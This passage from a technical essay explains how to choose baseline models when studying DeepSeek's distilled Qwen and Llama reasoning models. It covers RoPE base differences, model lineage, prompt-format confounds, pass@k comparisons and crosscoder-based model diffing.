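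The two models in the researcher's comparison use different RoPE bases: 1,000,000 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 for DeepSeek's 7B distilled model. The distilled model inherited its value from its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*, a copy of the parent's settings posted by the Hugging Face user danielhanchen, also has a base of 10,000, along with a context window of 4,096 tokens.

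The next table shows how far, in radians, five of the 64 pairs turn over 1,000 tokens. A full circle is about 6.3 radians.

| Pair | Base 10,000 (distilled) | Base 1,000,000 (instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 100 | 32 |
| 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 48 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 63 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Suppose the query and the key point the same way in pair 32, the middle pair, before rotation. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the instruct model rotates them 1 radian apart. The cosine is 0.54, so the match raises the attention score. The distilled model rotates them 10 radians apart, more than one and a half circles. The cosine is −0.84, so the same match lowers the score. At a distance of ten tokens, the cosines would be 1.00 and 0.995, and the difference in base would hardly matter.

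A higher base therefore makes it easier for distant tokens to contribute. Meta raised the base to 1,000,000 for this reason in a family of programming models (*Code Llama*, 2023). Earlier work summarized in *CoPE* (2026) suggests that heads match tokens by meaning through the slow pairs, whose angles change least as two tokens move apart.

The difference in RoPE base matters particularly for reasoning research, because a model that checks its work has to look back at something it wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens earlier. This difference alone would push heads in the distilled model to concentrate more on recent text than the same heads in the instruct model. A researcher who finds that pattern therefore can't conclude from it alone that reasoning training makes attention more local.

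The rotary position formula alone doesn't determine how much the difference in base affects these two networks. Each model learned its queries and keys with its own base, and can compensate for some of the difference by putting information into dimension pairs that rotate faster or slower.

*LongReD* (2025) provides some evidence from other models that such changes show up inside a network. Llama-3-8B, whose RoPE base is 500,000, was trained in two runs to handle texts of 32,768 tokens, each run using 256 million tokens. The new model's similarity to the original was 0.943 with a base of 5 million and 0.934 with a base of 50 million. Because the runs otherwise had the same window and amount of training, the small gap between them probably comes from the base. Most of the drop from 1 is common to both runs, and the extra training could have caused it as easily as the change of base. Either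 way, the training was meant to lengthen the context, so a researcher who compared the new model with the original would have found internal differences unrelated to learning to reason.

### Longer texts on an unchanged base

Developers usually raise the RoPE base when they train a model on longer texts, because a higher base slows the rotation and keeps the angles within the range the model has already been trained on. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair of dimensions turns by at most 0.47 radians within the 4,096 tokens on which the Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At 32,768 tokens, DeepSeek's limit for distillation, it turns by 3.8 radians, so the model would have to handle angles that did not occur in its earlier training.

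A common rule multiplies the old base by *t*^(*d*/(*d*−2)), where *t* is the ratio of the new length to the old one and *d* is the head size. With heads of size 128 and an old base of 10,000, going from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens gives a new base of about 83,000, and going to 16,384 gives about 41,000. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) tested the rule and found that higher values worked better. When Llama-3 was extended to 64,000 tokens, the best base was 8 million, twice what the rule suggested, and keeping the original 500,000 made performance significantly worse.

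DeepSeek kept 10,000. Other groups that trained Qwen's mathematical models on long reasoning did not.

| Model | Window in tokens | RoPE base | Value from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32,768 | 10,000 | 83,000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-L | 16,384 | 40,000 | 41,000 |
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | 32,768 | 300,000 | 83,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32,768 | 1,000,000 | 83,000 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-L is a copy of DeepSeek's starting checkpoint with one setting changed. Its publisher, the user yangzhch6, followed LUFFY, an earlier reasoning-training project. OpenR1-Qwen-7B comes from Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's work. Its parent is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a sibling of the DeepSeek model's parent. When zhuzhuyue, a Hugging Face user, asked how the model's settings came to differ from its parent's, the reply was to download the parent, edit two numbers in its configuration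 file and start training from the edited copy. So even a distilled model and its own parent can differ in base, which affects any comparison between them. DeepSeek's 7B model and its parent both have a base of 10,000, so that comparison avoids the problem.

Theory and experiments on other models both suggest that DeepSeek's choice should have made its model worse at using long texts. Men and colleagues calculated the lowest base at which a head can still give more attention to a similar token than to a random one at every distance up to a given length. For 32,000 tokens, it is 640,000. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on texts of that length with a range of bases. The resulting models predicted text about equally well, but those with bases below 640,000 were much worse at finding a particular sentence in a long document. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), which introduced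 the method Qwen later used to increase its base, reports a similar result. Llama 2 with its base left at 10,000 could not attend beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long texts.

These results do not measure the distilled model itself. Men and colleagues describe their bound as not very strict, since information can also travel through several layers in shorter hops. By the same bound, a base of 10,000 is too low even for 2,000 tokens, yet many working models have used it at 4,096. DeepSeek's 7B model also solves more than half the problems in a hard mathematics competition with traces of many thousands of tokens. Perhaps it rarely needs to look far back, because restating intermediate results throughout the trace keeps them nearby. If so, some of the restating that researchers see in this model could compensate for its position settings, and a distilled model with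 a higher base might restate less.

Sample length further complicates the first bracket. The parent had a window of 4,096 tokens during its mathematics training, but the average mathematics sample in the distillation set has 6,094 tokens, so about a third of it falls outside that window. The model therefore had to learn to work over longer distances while it learned to reason like DeepSeek-R1. If the researcher switches to the correct parent and finds that some long-range attention heads have changed, she still can't tell whether the longer samples or the new way of reasoning changed them.

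### Where the mathematical branch began

Qwen lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and so far Qwen2.5-7B has been treated as the nearest common ancestor of the researcher's pair. The RoPE settings cast some doubt on this.

The Qwen team pretrained its general models on texts of 4,096 tokens with a RoPE base of 10,000, then moved to 32,768 tokens and a base of 1,000,000 in the final stage. The published Qwen2.5-7B has been through that stage, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a window of 4,096 tokens and a base of 10,000, the same settings used before it. The simplest explanation is that the team started the math model from an earlier checkpoint that it never released.

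The team had done this with the previous generation. Yang and colleagues write that they started Qwen2-Math from "intermediate checkpoints" of the Qwen2 base models. The team also raised Qwen2's RoPE base only in the final phase of pretraining, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same two values. The team also seems to use the name "base model" loosely. For a later long-context series, it continued training from what the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) calls an intermediate version of the Qwen2.5 base models.

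For Qwen2.5-Math itself, however, the documentation says only that the team started from the "Qwen2.5 series base models", with a setup similar to the earlier one. The math model probably split off before Qwen2.5's long-context training, though this is an inference. The team could instead have taken the finished Qwen2.5-7B and set the RoPE base back to 10,000 by editing one number, and a trillion tokens would be plenty for the model to readjust. But that would have thrown away the long-context training they had just done, with no obvious benefit.

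If it is right, the second bracket needs a new label. Write *U* for the unreleased checkpoint. Then

math base − general base = (math base − *U*) − (general base − *U*)

The first term on the right is the change from mathematics pretraining, and the second comes from the long-context stage, which the mathematical branch missed. The original identity still holds algebraically, but the 0.25 in the invented example would now be the effect of mathematics pretraining minus the effect of the long-context stage, and the researcher can't separate the two without *U*. The first bracket is unaffected, because the distilled model and its parent are both public.

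### Tokens, templates and embeddings

The remaining differences are small by comparison, but they can distort a measurement badly if nobody notices them.

All Qwen2.5 models share a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens and 22 control tokens, which mark things like the end of a text or the start of a turn. DeepSeek changed the tokenizers slightly for its distilled models. One visible result is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ends an answer with token 151645, while the distilled model and its parent use 151643. A prompt formatted for one model may therefore contain control tokens that rarely or never had that role in the other model's training. It is safest to print both lists of control tokens and compare them entry by entry, since the same token number can have a different meaning in each model.

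A chat template is the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before the model reads it. If each model gets the same question in its own template, the question may begin at a different position, after different tokens, which affects every activation that follows. The problem is worst at the end of the prompt, where many studies measure activations. DeepSeek-R1's format opens the response with a marker for the start of the reasoning, which Qwen's instruct format doesn't have, so at that point one model is about to generate reasoning and the other an answer. Giving both models plain text without a template removes this difference, but it also removes the format each model was trained to respond to.

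Software can also introduce differences between the models. On DeepSeek's repository page for the 7B model, a user reported that the tokenizer's settings wrongly specify a tokenizer type meant for Llama models. Under version 5.7.0 of the Transformers library, this made the tokenizer drop spaces and line breaks from ordinary text, so that one sentence came back as "Hello!I'mDeepSeek-R1,anartificialintelligenceassistant." The problem disappeared when the user loaded the Qwen tokenizer instead. A researcher with the faulty setup would give the distilled model text without spaces and the instruct model normal text, and their activations would differ as a result. She can catch this by turning the tokens back into text before the experiment.

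At 1.5B, the network's layout also differs. A language model uses a table to turn tokens into numbers at the input and a table to turn its final activations into predictions, and the same table can do both jobs. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists the 1.5B model as "tied", meaning it uses a single table, while the configuration of DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model has two. DeepSeek probably made the change, because the distilled model's parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, comes from the tied general model and further pretraining doesn't normally separate the tables. The parent's configuration file would show whether this is right.

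The distilled model's second table adds 151,936 × 1,536 weights, or about 233 million, which is a lot for a model of this size. It also affects the logit lens, a popular method in which a researcher applies the output table to a middle layer's activations to see which token they favor. The instruct model uses one table for both input and output, while the distilled model's output table could change independently during distillation. The logit lens could therefore give different results for the two models even where their activations match. At 7B, both models have separate input and output tables.

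### The shorter lists for the other models

Most of these differences come from the mathematical branch, so they are absent in the models DeepSeek trained from other starting checkpoints. Each column below compares a distilled model with its usual instruct version.

| Difference | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B, 32B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
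| Instruction tuning of the comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mathematics pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Missing long-context stage | Likely | Likely | No | No | No |
| RoPE base | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Control tokens and template | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate embedding tables | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The "No" entries for the RoPE base follow from the models' lineage. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B had already gone through the long-context stage before DeepSeek and the Qwen team tuned them, so the distilled and instruct models of each size should both have a base of 1,000,000. DeepSeek altered some configurations, so the two models' configuration files are worth checking.

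The 14B and 32B models also avoid the complication with text length. Their parents could already handle 32,768 tokens before distillation, so a change in the distilled models' long-range attention heads is easier to attribute to the content of the samples. If such a change appears in the 7B model but not in the 14B one, the position settings are an obvious possible cause, as are the mathematics training and the size of the network.

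For the 8B Llama model, the instruction tuning to be subtracted is Meta's, which used different examples and rewards from Qwen's, so the third bracket differs from the one in the Qwen pairs. If a study finds the same gap between distilled and instruct models in both families, that is some evidence that distillation causes it, because otherwise two different kinds of instruction tuning would have to produce the same gap by coincidence. The evidence isn't conclusive, since all instruction tuning shares some aims, such as brevity and helpfulness, which could produce the gap in both families.

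In the 70B pair, the remaining difference comes from the whole distillation set, including its general samples and house style, and from the accompanying changes to the tokens and template.

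## Choosing the comparison model

No comparator for DeepSeek's 7B model is right for every study. Each candidate leaves different training in the difference, so when the researcher picks one she also picks the question her experiment can answer. Write *D* for the change that distillation made to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *M* for the mathematics pretraining before it, *I* for the tuning that produced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and *J* for the tuning that produced Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For anything she can measure on one model at a time, the four obvious comparators give:

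- distilled − Qwen2.5-Math-7B = *D*
- distilled − Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct = *D* − *J*
- distilled − Qwen2.5-7B = *D* + *M*
- distilled − Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct = *D* + *M* − *I*

### Four candidates for the 7B model

DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so any difference between that model and the distilled one is the effect of the whole training run, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused it. The comparison is also awkward to run, because a base model has no consistent way of responding to requests and Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a context window of only 4,096 tokens.

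With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, she compares two ways of training the same checkpoint to solve problems. Both models answer requests, and *M* cancels out. But a difference between them can come from either the distillation or the Qwen team's instruct training, and the instruct training has a large effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 55.4 on the MATH competition problems, and Yang and colleagues report 83.6 for the instruct version, though the prompts may differ. The instruct model is also a math specialist, so a gap on commonsense questions may only show that she used it for something it wasn't made for.

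A comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the right one for somebody who has to decide which of these two finished products to deploy, or who wants to know whether the reasoning model is easier to mislead than the chat model it would replace. Lineage doesn't affect that decision. The comparison is also easy to run, since both models accept chat-formatted questions. However, any difference is hard to explain because it combines the effects of *M*, *I* and the position settings.

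Qwen2.5-7B is a good comparison for studying the total change from a general pretrained model to a reasoning model. It is most useful alongside the starting checkpoint, because the gap between the two base models estimates how much of an observed difference existed before distillation. It has the same prompting problem as the starting checkpoint, and her measurement of *M* also includes the effects of the different RoPE base and probably the long-context stage.

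### The argument for instruct models

When a base model gives a wrong answer, it may be unable to solve the problem, or it may not be answering the question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, call this ambiguity the instruction-following confound. For example, a textbook can print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that continues a question in this way has predicted the text well, but software that reads only the first letter of the answer will count this as a reasoning error.

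Chan and colleagues tested this point on 13 base models with simple logic. Half of the 15,200 prompts had a valid form (if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner; Ann had lunch; therefore...). The other half replaced the second premise with "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. Most of the models completed nearly all the prompts of both kinds by writing out the half of the first sentence that the prompt had not yet repeated. This produces a valid conclusion for the first kind of prompt and a fallacy for the second. They conclude that neither result is good evidence of how the model reasons, and they recommend instruct models for studies of reasoning.

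The same concern lies behind the instruct baselines in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, the cognitive study of all six distilled models, which wanted to keep learning to chat from passing for learning to reason. This is a sensible worry, since part of the distillation set does teach general behaviour. The question is whether subtracting an instruct model removes that part's effect. Suppose that each kind of tuning splits into a part that teaches the model to follow instructions and a part that does everything else. Then

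*D* − *J* = (*D*_follow − *J*_follow) + *D*_rest − *J*_rest

The study is meant to measure *D*_rest. The subtraction gives this quantity only if both tunings taught instruction following equally well and the Qwen team's tuning taught nothing else.

The second condition is false at 7B, where the Qwen team's tuning came with a gain of about 28 points on MATH. The first is doubtful too, because the models can differ in instruction following, the ability that the instruct comparator is supposed to equalize. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 73.9 and DeepSeek's 7B distilled model 61.7 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The cognitive study used the mathematical instruct version at this size, which may score differently.

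A model can learn to reason without this loss. The same project trained its own reasoning model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it scored 72.3. Its training data included reasoning about instructions, which probably helped, and it started from a model that could already follow them. Training on reasoning traces alone can reduce instruction following. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B fell from 49.0 to 35.4 percent on IFEval after 40 steps of training on mathematical traces, although its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, rose from 65.7 to 73.6. DeepSeek's general samples may have prevented a similar drop in its own students.

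### What the cognitive study found

The researchers tested whether models spend more effort on the problems that people find harder. They used human reaction times that an earlier project had recorded for arithmetic, syllogisms, two other kinds of logic problem and everyday causal judgments. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote with these times. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the six instruct models and 0.34 for the six distilled ones. The researchers concluded that the distilled models fell below "their own pre-distillation baselines" and that distillation had overwritten the models' earlier, efficient habits.

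Only the 70B baseline is a pre-distillation model. The study did not test the checkpoints that the other five distilled models came from. If those checkpoints had averaged 0.30 (an invented figure), distillation would have slightly improved the match with human effort, to 0.34, and the Qwen team's and Meta's tuning would have improved it much more, to 0.53. The same two averages are equally compatible with distillation having weakened the match.

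The study attributes human-like effort to reinforcement learning and argues that imitation fails to pass it on. It also argues that supervised fine-tuning as such can't explain the low scores, because both groups of models had it. But the Qwen2.5 instruct models also went through reinforcement learning, partly on problems with checked answers, while DeepSeek's distilled models had none. On the study's own theory, one would expect the instruct models to score higher even if distillation had done no damage.

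The researchers also measured effort differently in the two groups. They counted only the tokens in the thinking section for the distilled models, but for the instruct models they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and counted the whole reply. The paper's claim that distilled models inflate their earlier output by a factor of about 2.44 is based on comparing tokens per correct answer between paired models. In five of the six pairs the models are siblings, so the factor doesn't measure how much longer any one model's answers became.

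The result is still informative as a description. DeepSeek's distilled models, as released, track human difficulty less closely than instruct models of the same size, which matters to anyone using reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty. Showing that distillation caused the difference would require the same measurements on the starting checkpoints.

### The weakness of the starting checkpoint

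Those measurements would have been hard to get, because a base model's score depends heavily on how it is prompted. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same mathematics problems in four formats, allowing up to 3,000 tokens per answer.

| Format | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 69.0 | 38.2 |
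| Qwen's chat format for mathematics | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek's R1 format, a description of an assistant that thinks inside tags | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every row uses the same weights. A researcher who used DeepSeek's format would attribute the distilled model's entire MATH-500 score to distillation, while one who used the bare question would attribute 69 fewer points to it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen team's pretraining data joined questions directly to their answers, in which case the bare question is the format closest to what the model was trained on.

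Even the first words of a reply can matter this much. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing the base model Olmo-3-7B to open its answers with two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 percent. Olmo's training data contained synthetic reasoning traces, most of which open with "Okay", so the same cue might do little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the result shows that a base model can appear to lack an ability it has.

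### Making the starting checkpoint usable

One remedy is to give both models the same plain-text prompt. Plain text is not the distilled model's usual format, so the researcher can repeat the experiment in the usual one and keep only the findings that hold in both.

Choosing the best prompt format for each model is fair when comparing accuracy, because it lets each model perform well, but it is a poor choice for comparing activations, because the two models would receive different text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses Qwen's mathematical format for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a plain-text format for Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining had not included special chat tokens. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) runs Qwen2.5-32B without a template, after finding that the template changed the model's score considerably.

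Worked examples in the prompt are the traditional way to get a base model to answer. Chan and colleagues accept them in principle but warn that a model may copy surface patterns in them, such as how often each answer occurs. Worked examples also lower Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score compared with the question alone.

To compare the models' internals, it is usually best to run both over the same finished text rather than have either write its own. Wang and colleagues did this with answers written by the models trained with reinforcement learning. The base and trained models' next-token predictions differed most at the first two positions and largely agreed after that. When the same models wrote their own answers, they diverged from the start, and each was then continuing a different text. A distilled model may well disagree with its starting checkpoint at many more positions, since it learned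 from another model's writing.

Even when both models are given the same fixed text, the choice of text affects the comparison. A trace written by the distilled model is more typical of that model's output than of the base's, so part of any difference will come from this mismatch. Testing on texts from both models and some written by people makes the effect visible. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the texts should also fit within 4,096 tokens. Fixed text doesn't entirely remove the instruction-following confound, because a model trained to answer a question may represent it differently from one trained only to continue it.

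### Four models from one checkpoint

Another way to be fair to a base model is to let it try many times. If it answers properly only once in twenty attempts, a single attempt mostly measures its manners. The measure called pass@*k* gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it, researchers collect *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

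where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With one correct answer in ten, pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@5 is 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@*k* to compare four models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its instruct version, a version that Liu and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's 7B distilled model. The other three descend from the first, so *M* drops out of every pair. The distilled model's curve lies clearly above the base model's at every *k*. They conclude that distillation gave the model new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improved how well models find solutions the base model could already reach.

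The number of attempts matters, as Yue and colleagues' figures for a related case show. On MATH-500, the general base model Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 34.5, and a version trained with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO had 74.4. At 256 attempts, the two scored 96.2 and 97.2. On a harder set of problems used for the training, longer training raised pass@1 from 9.9 to 42.5 but lowered pass@256 from 67.2 to 64.3. Most of the gain at one attempt therefore comes from problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Some of those successes could be lucky guesses, but when Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, they found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

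This design measures the effect of distillation much better than a single instruct comparator would. Comparing with the base model isolates *D*, and the other two models show what different training does to the same checkpoint. If any tuning on mathematics were enough to raise the curve at large *k*, the curve for the model trained with reinforcement learning should have risen there too.

However, the design doesn't equalize the amount of training. Liu and colleagues trained their model for 27 hours on eight GPUs, using only problems from MATH, while DeepSeek trained its model on about 800,000 long samples, going through them two or three times. A longer reinforcement-learning run might have done more, but *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that training length isn't the whole explanation. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B was still well behind the 32B distilled model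 on every benchmark. Part of the distilled model's advantage may also be that it can work at greater length, since Yue and colleagues usually allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, four times what Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained to handle.

Two other projects support parts of the finding. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reports that distillation substantially raised pass@*k* in a small model from another family, although reinforcement learning then added about seven more points. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's pass@256 level or slightly lower. The base model had already reached 97.2 percent on the training problems, so it had little room to improve there.

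### What a shared ancestor secures

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested in two ways whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In one test they replaced the reasoning with random steps, which should change the answer if the model relies on its reasoning. In the other they added a false hint to the question ("I think the answer is..."), which should not change the answer. They called a model's behaviour on a task ideal if the reasoning had a statistically significant effect on accuracy and the hint did not.

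Fu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, noting that both come from Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled model was more accurate on average (0.84 against 0.76), but each model was ideal on three of six tasks, and they concluded that distillation brings no causal improvement over ordinary instruction tuning.

The shared ancestor rules out the extra mathematics and the different RoPE base that complicate the 7B comparison. The difference between the scores is still *D* − *I*, with both terms now measured from the 32B base. A tie means that the two kinds of training had the same effect on the score, which is all the paper's comparison with instruction tuning requires. It doesn't mean that distillation had no effect on the base model. Both kinds of training improved the base if it had been ideal on one task, and made it worse if it had been ideal on five.

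The second possibility is realistic. Elsewhere in the paper, Fu and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The base model was ideal on three tasks (with four worked examples in the prompt), the instruction-tuned version on none, and a version further trained on human preferences on one. If instruction tuning did similar damage to Qwen2.5-32B, the tie would mean that distillation did as much damage as instruction tuning.

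The two models tied at three tasks each, but they were both ideal on only one, the FOLIO logic problems. The instruct model was also ideal on multiplication and on ProofWriter, another set of logic problems, and the distilled model was also ideal on addition and MATH-500. On addition, the false hint reduced the instruct model's accuracy by 19.7 percent and the distilled model's by 2.2 percent. Some of the classifications are close calls, since the distilled model's 2.3 percent loss on multiplication was significant but its 2.2 percent loss on addition was not.

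Later in the same paper, Fu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems, one by distillation and the other by reinforcement learning. The distilled copy did better on MATH-500 but worse when they added irrelevant numbers to the questions. The starting model and the problems were the same, so the difference comes from the training method, including what the written traces contain that a reward does not.

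### From question to comparator

The table lists comparison models for DeepSeek's 7B model. For the 14B, 32B and Llama 8B models, the starting checkpoint is the general base, so the rows about mathematics pretraining don't apply.

| Research question | Comparator | What stays mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| What did DeepSeek's distillation change? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | General samples, style, longer texts; prompt format unless controlled |
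| How does distillation differ from Qwen's tuning of the same checkpoint? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Either model's training can cause the difference |
| How does distillation differ from reinforcement learning? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning | Amount of training, choice of problems |
| How much of a difference existed before distillation? | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B together | Long-context stage, RoPE base |
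| What is the total change from general pretraining to the finished model? | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics pretraining, distillation, position settings |
| Does a difference reflect answering requests in general? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct together | Mathematical skill that Qwen's tuning added |
| How does the model differ from the chat model a user might choose instead? | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Everything, which is acceptable if the claim is only descriptive |

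## Comparing internals with the actual starting checkpoint

Three studies set out to compare DeepSeek's distilled models with their starting checkpoints, each using a different method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* lists the correct parent for each of the four distilled models it covers. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the correct parent, comparing DeepSeek's 8B distilled model with Llama-3.1-8B.

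In the earliest study, *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) examined the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models but referred only to "the base model", without naming a checkpoint. At 14B, this most likely means Qwen2.5-14B, the true parent. At 1.5B and 7B, it could mean either the general Qwen2.5 model or the math version that DeepSeek used.

### One dictionary for two models

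Baek and Tegmark used a crosscoder, a tool that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). It builds on the sparse autoencoder. The individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to anything recognizable, so a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Ideally, each feature responds to something a person can name. But autoencoders trained separately on two models produce separate dictionaries, and it is hard to match the features in one with those in the other. A crosscoder instead learns a single dictionary for both models.

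1. Run models A and B on the same text and record their activations **a**ᴬ and **a**ᴮ at a chosen layer.
2. From both activations together, compute one number *f*ᵢ for each feature *i*, which is how active the feature is at this token. It is zero for most features.
3. Rebuild each model's activation from its own set of directions. Model A's estimate **â**ᴬ is the sum of *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢᴬ over all features plus a constant, and model B's uses **d**ᵢᴮ in the same way.
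4. Adjust the crosscoder's weights to make this quantity small:

*L* = ‖**a**ᴬ − **â**ᴬ‖² + ‖**a**ᴮ − **â**ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the activations. The last is a penalty on using features at all, and λ sets its weight. Each feature has one activity but two directions, so a researcher can compare the lengths of the directions to see which model the feature belongs to:

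share = ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖ / (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

If A is the base model and B the distilled one, a share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A share near 1 means only the distilled model uses it.

The crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths separately, which encourages features that belong to one model. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in one model and a small length ε in the other. The small direction adds ε to the sum. If the penalty used the combined length √(1 + ε²) instead, the small direction would add only about ε²/2, so removing it would barely reduce the penalty.

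Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was trained from. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and most of these were not immediately interpretable. Nearly all the shared features pointed in the same direction in both models, but a few thousand did not. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these represent old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

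### Self-reflection features in the distilled models

Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on activations from halfway through each network. They used 400 million tokens of text, half of it general and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Most features had a share close to 0.5, and the number of features fell exponentially towards either end of the scale.

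GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of the 100 features nearest each end. One feature at the distilled end was for self-reflection. It was active where the model noted a possible mistake in its own reasoning, often around the word "wait". Another was active where the model checked a computation.

Baek and Tegmark tested such features in two ways. In an ablation experiment, they zeroed the activity of features that had a share above 0.5 and were often active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" or "Alternatively". The distilled model's score for the word dropped considerably, while the base model's hardly changed. In a steering experiment, they added a single feature's direction to the distilled model as it wrote. One feature made it recheck its answer to 5 − 1 repeatedly and at great length. Another made it finish a number-sequence problem in a few confident lines. Manipulating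 the corresponding features in the base model did not make it correct itself more.

The ablation result is weaker than it looks because a share above 0.5 means that the feature's direction is longer in the distilled model, so deleting the feature subtracts more from that model by construction. The steering result does not have this problem and is good evidence that the directions affect how long the distilled model reasons, but it can't show when the model acquired them.

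Baek and Tegmark also found that the average share was highest at 14B, and suggest that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But the average reflects only the net change. If distillation added a thousand features and removed a thousand, the average would stay at 0.5. It would also rise if the distilled model's activations were longer overall. Counting the features near each end of the scale would show more directly whether larger distilled models have more features of their own.

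Another of their findings depends heavily on the unnamed comparator. They measured how neatly each model arranges related pairs of words, as in "man is to woman as king is to queen". At 1.5B the base model generally did better than the distilled one, but at 14B the distilled model did better on every type of pair. They conclude that distillation gives larger models better-structured representations. If the 1.5B comparator was the general Qwen2.5-1.5B, another explanation is that the small distilled model had extensive extra training on mathematics, which the 14B model did not have, and that this might have disturbed how it represents general vocabulary. This explanation fails if the comparator was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the same mathematics training.

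### How the penalty makes shared features look unique

Even with the right checkpoint, a crosscoder can assign a feature to the wrong model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the original sparsity penalty causes this.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Take a single feature in isolation, and suppose that when it is active it contributes an amount *p* to the distilled model's activation and a smaller amount *q* to the base model's. The crosscoder chooses its estimates *p*′ and *q*′ to minimize

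(*p* − *p*′)² + (*q* − *q*′)² + λ(*p*′ + *q*′)

The best choice reduces each amount by λ/2, and any amount smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. With λ = 0.4, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.2, the estimates are 0.8 and 0. The share is then exactly 1, so the feature appears to exist only in the distilled model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

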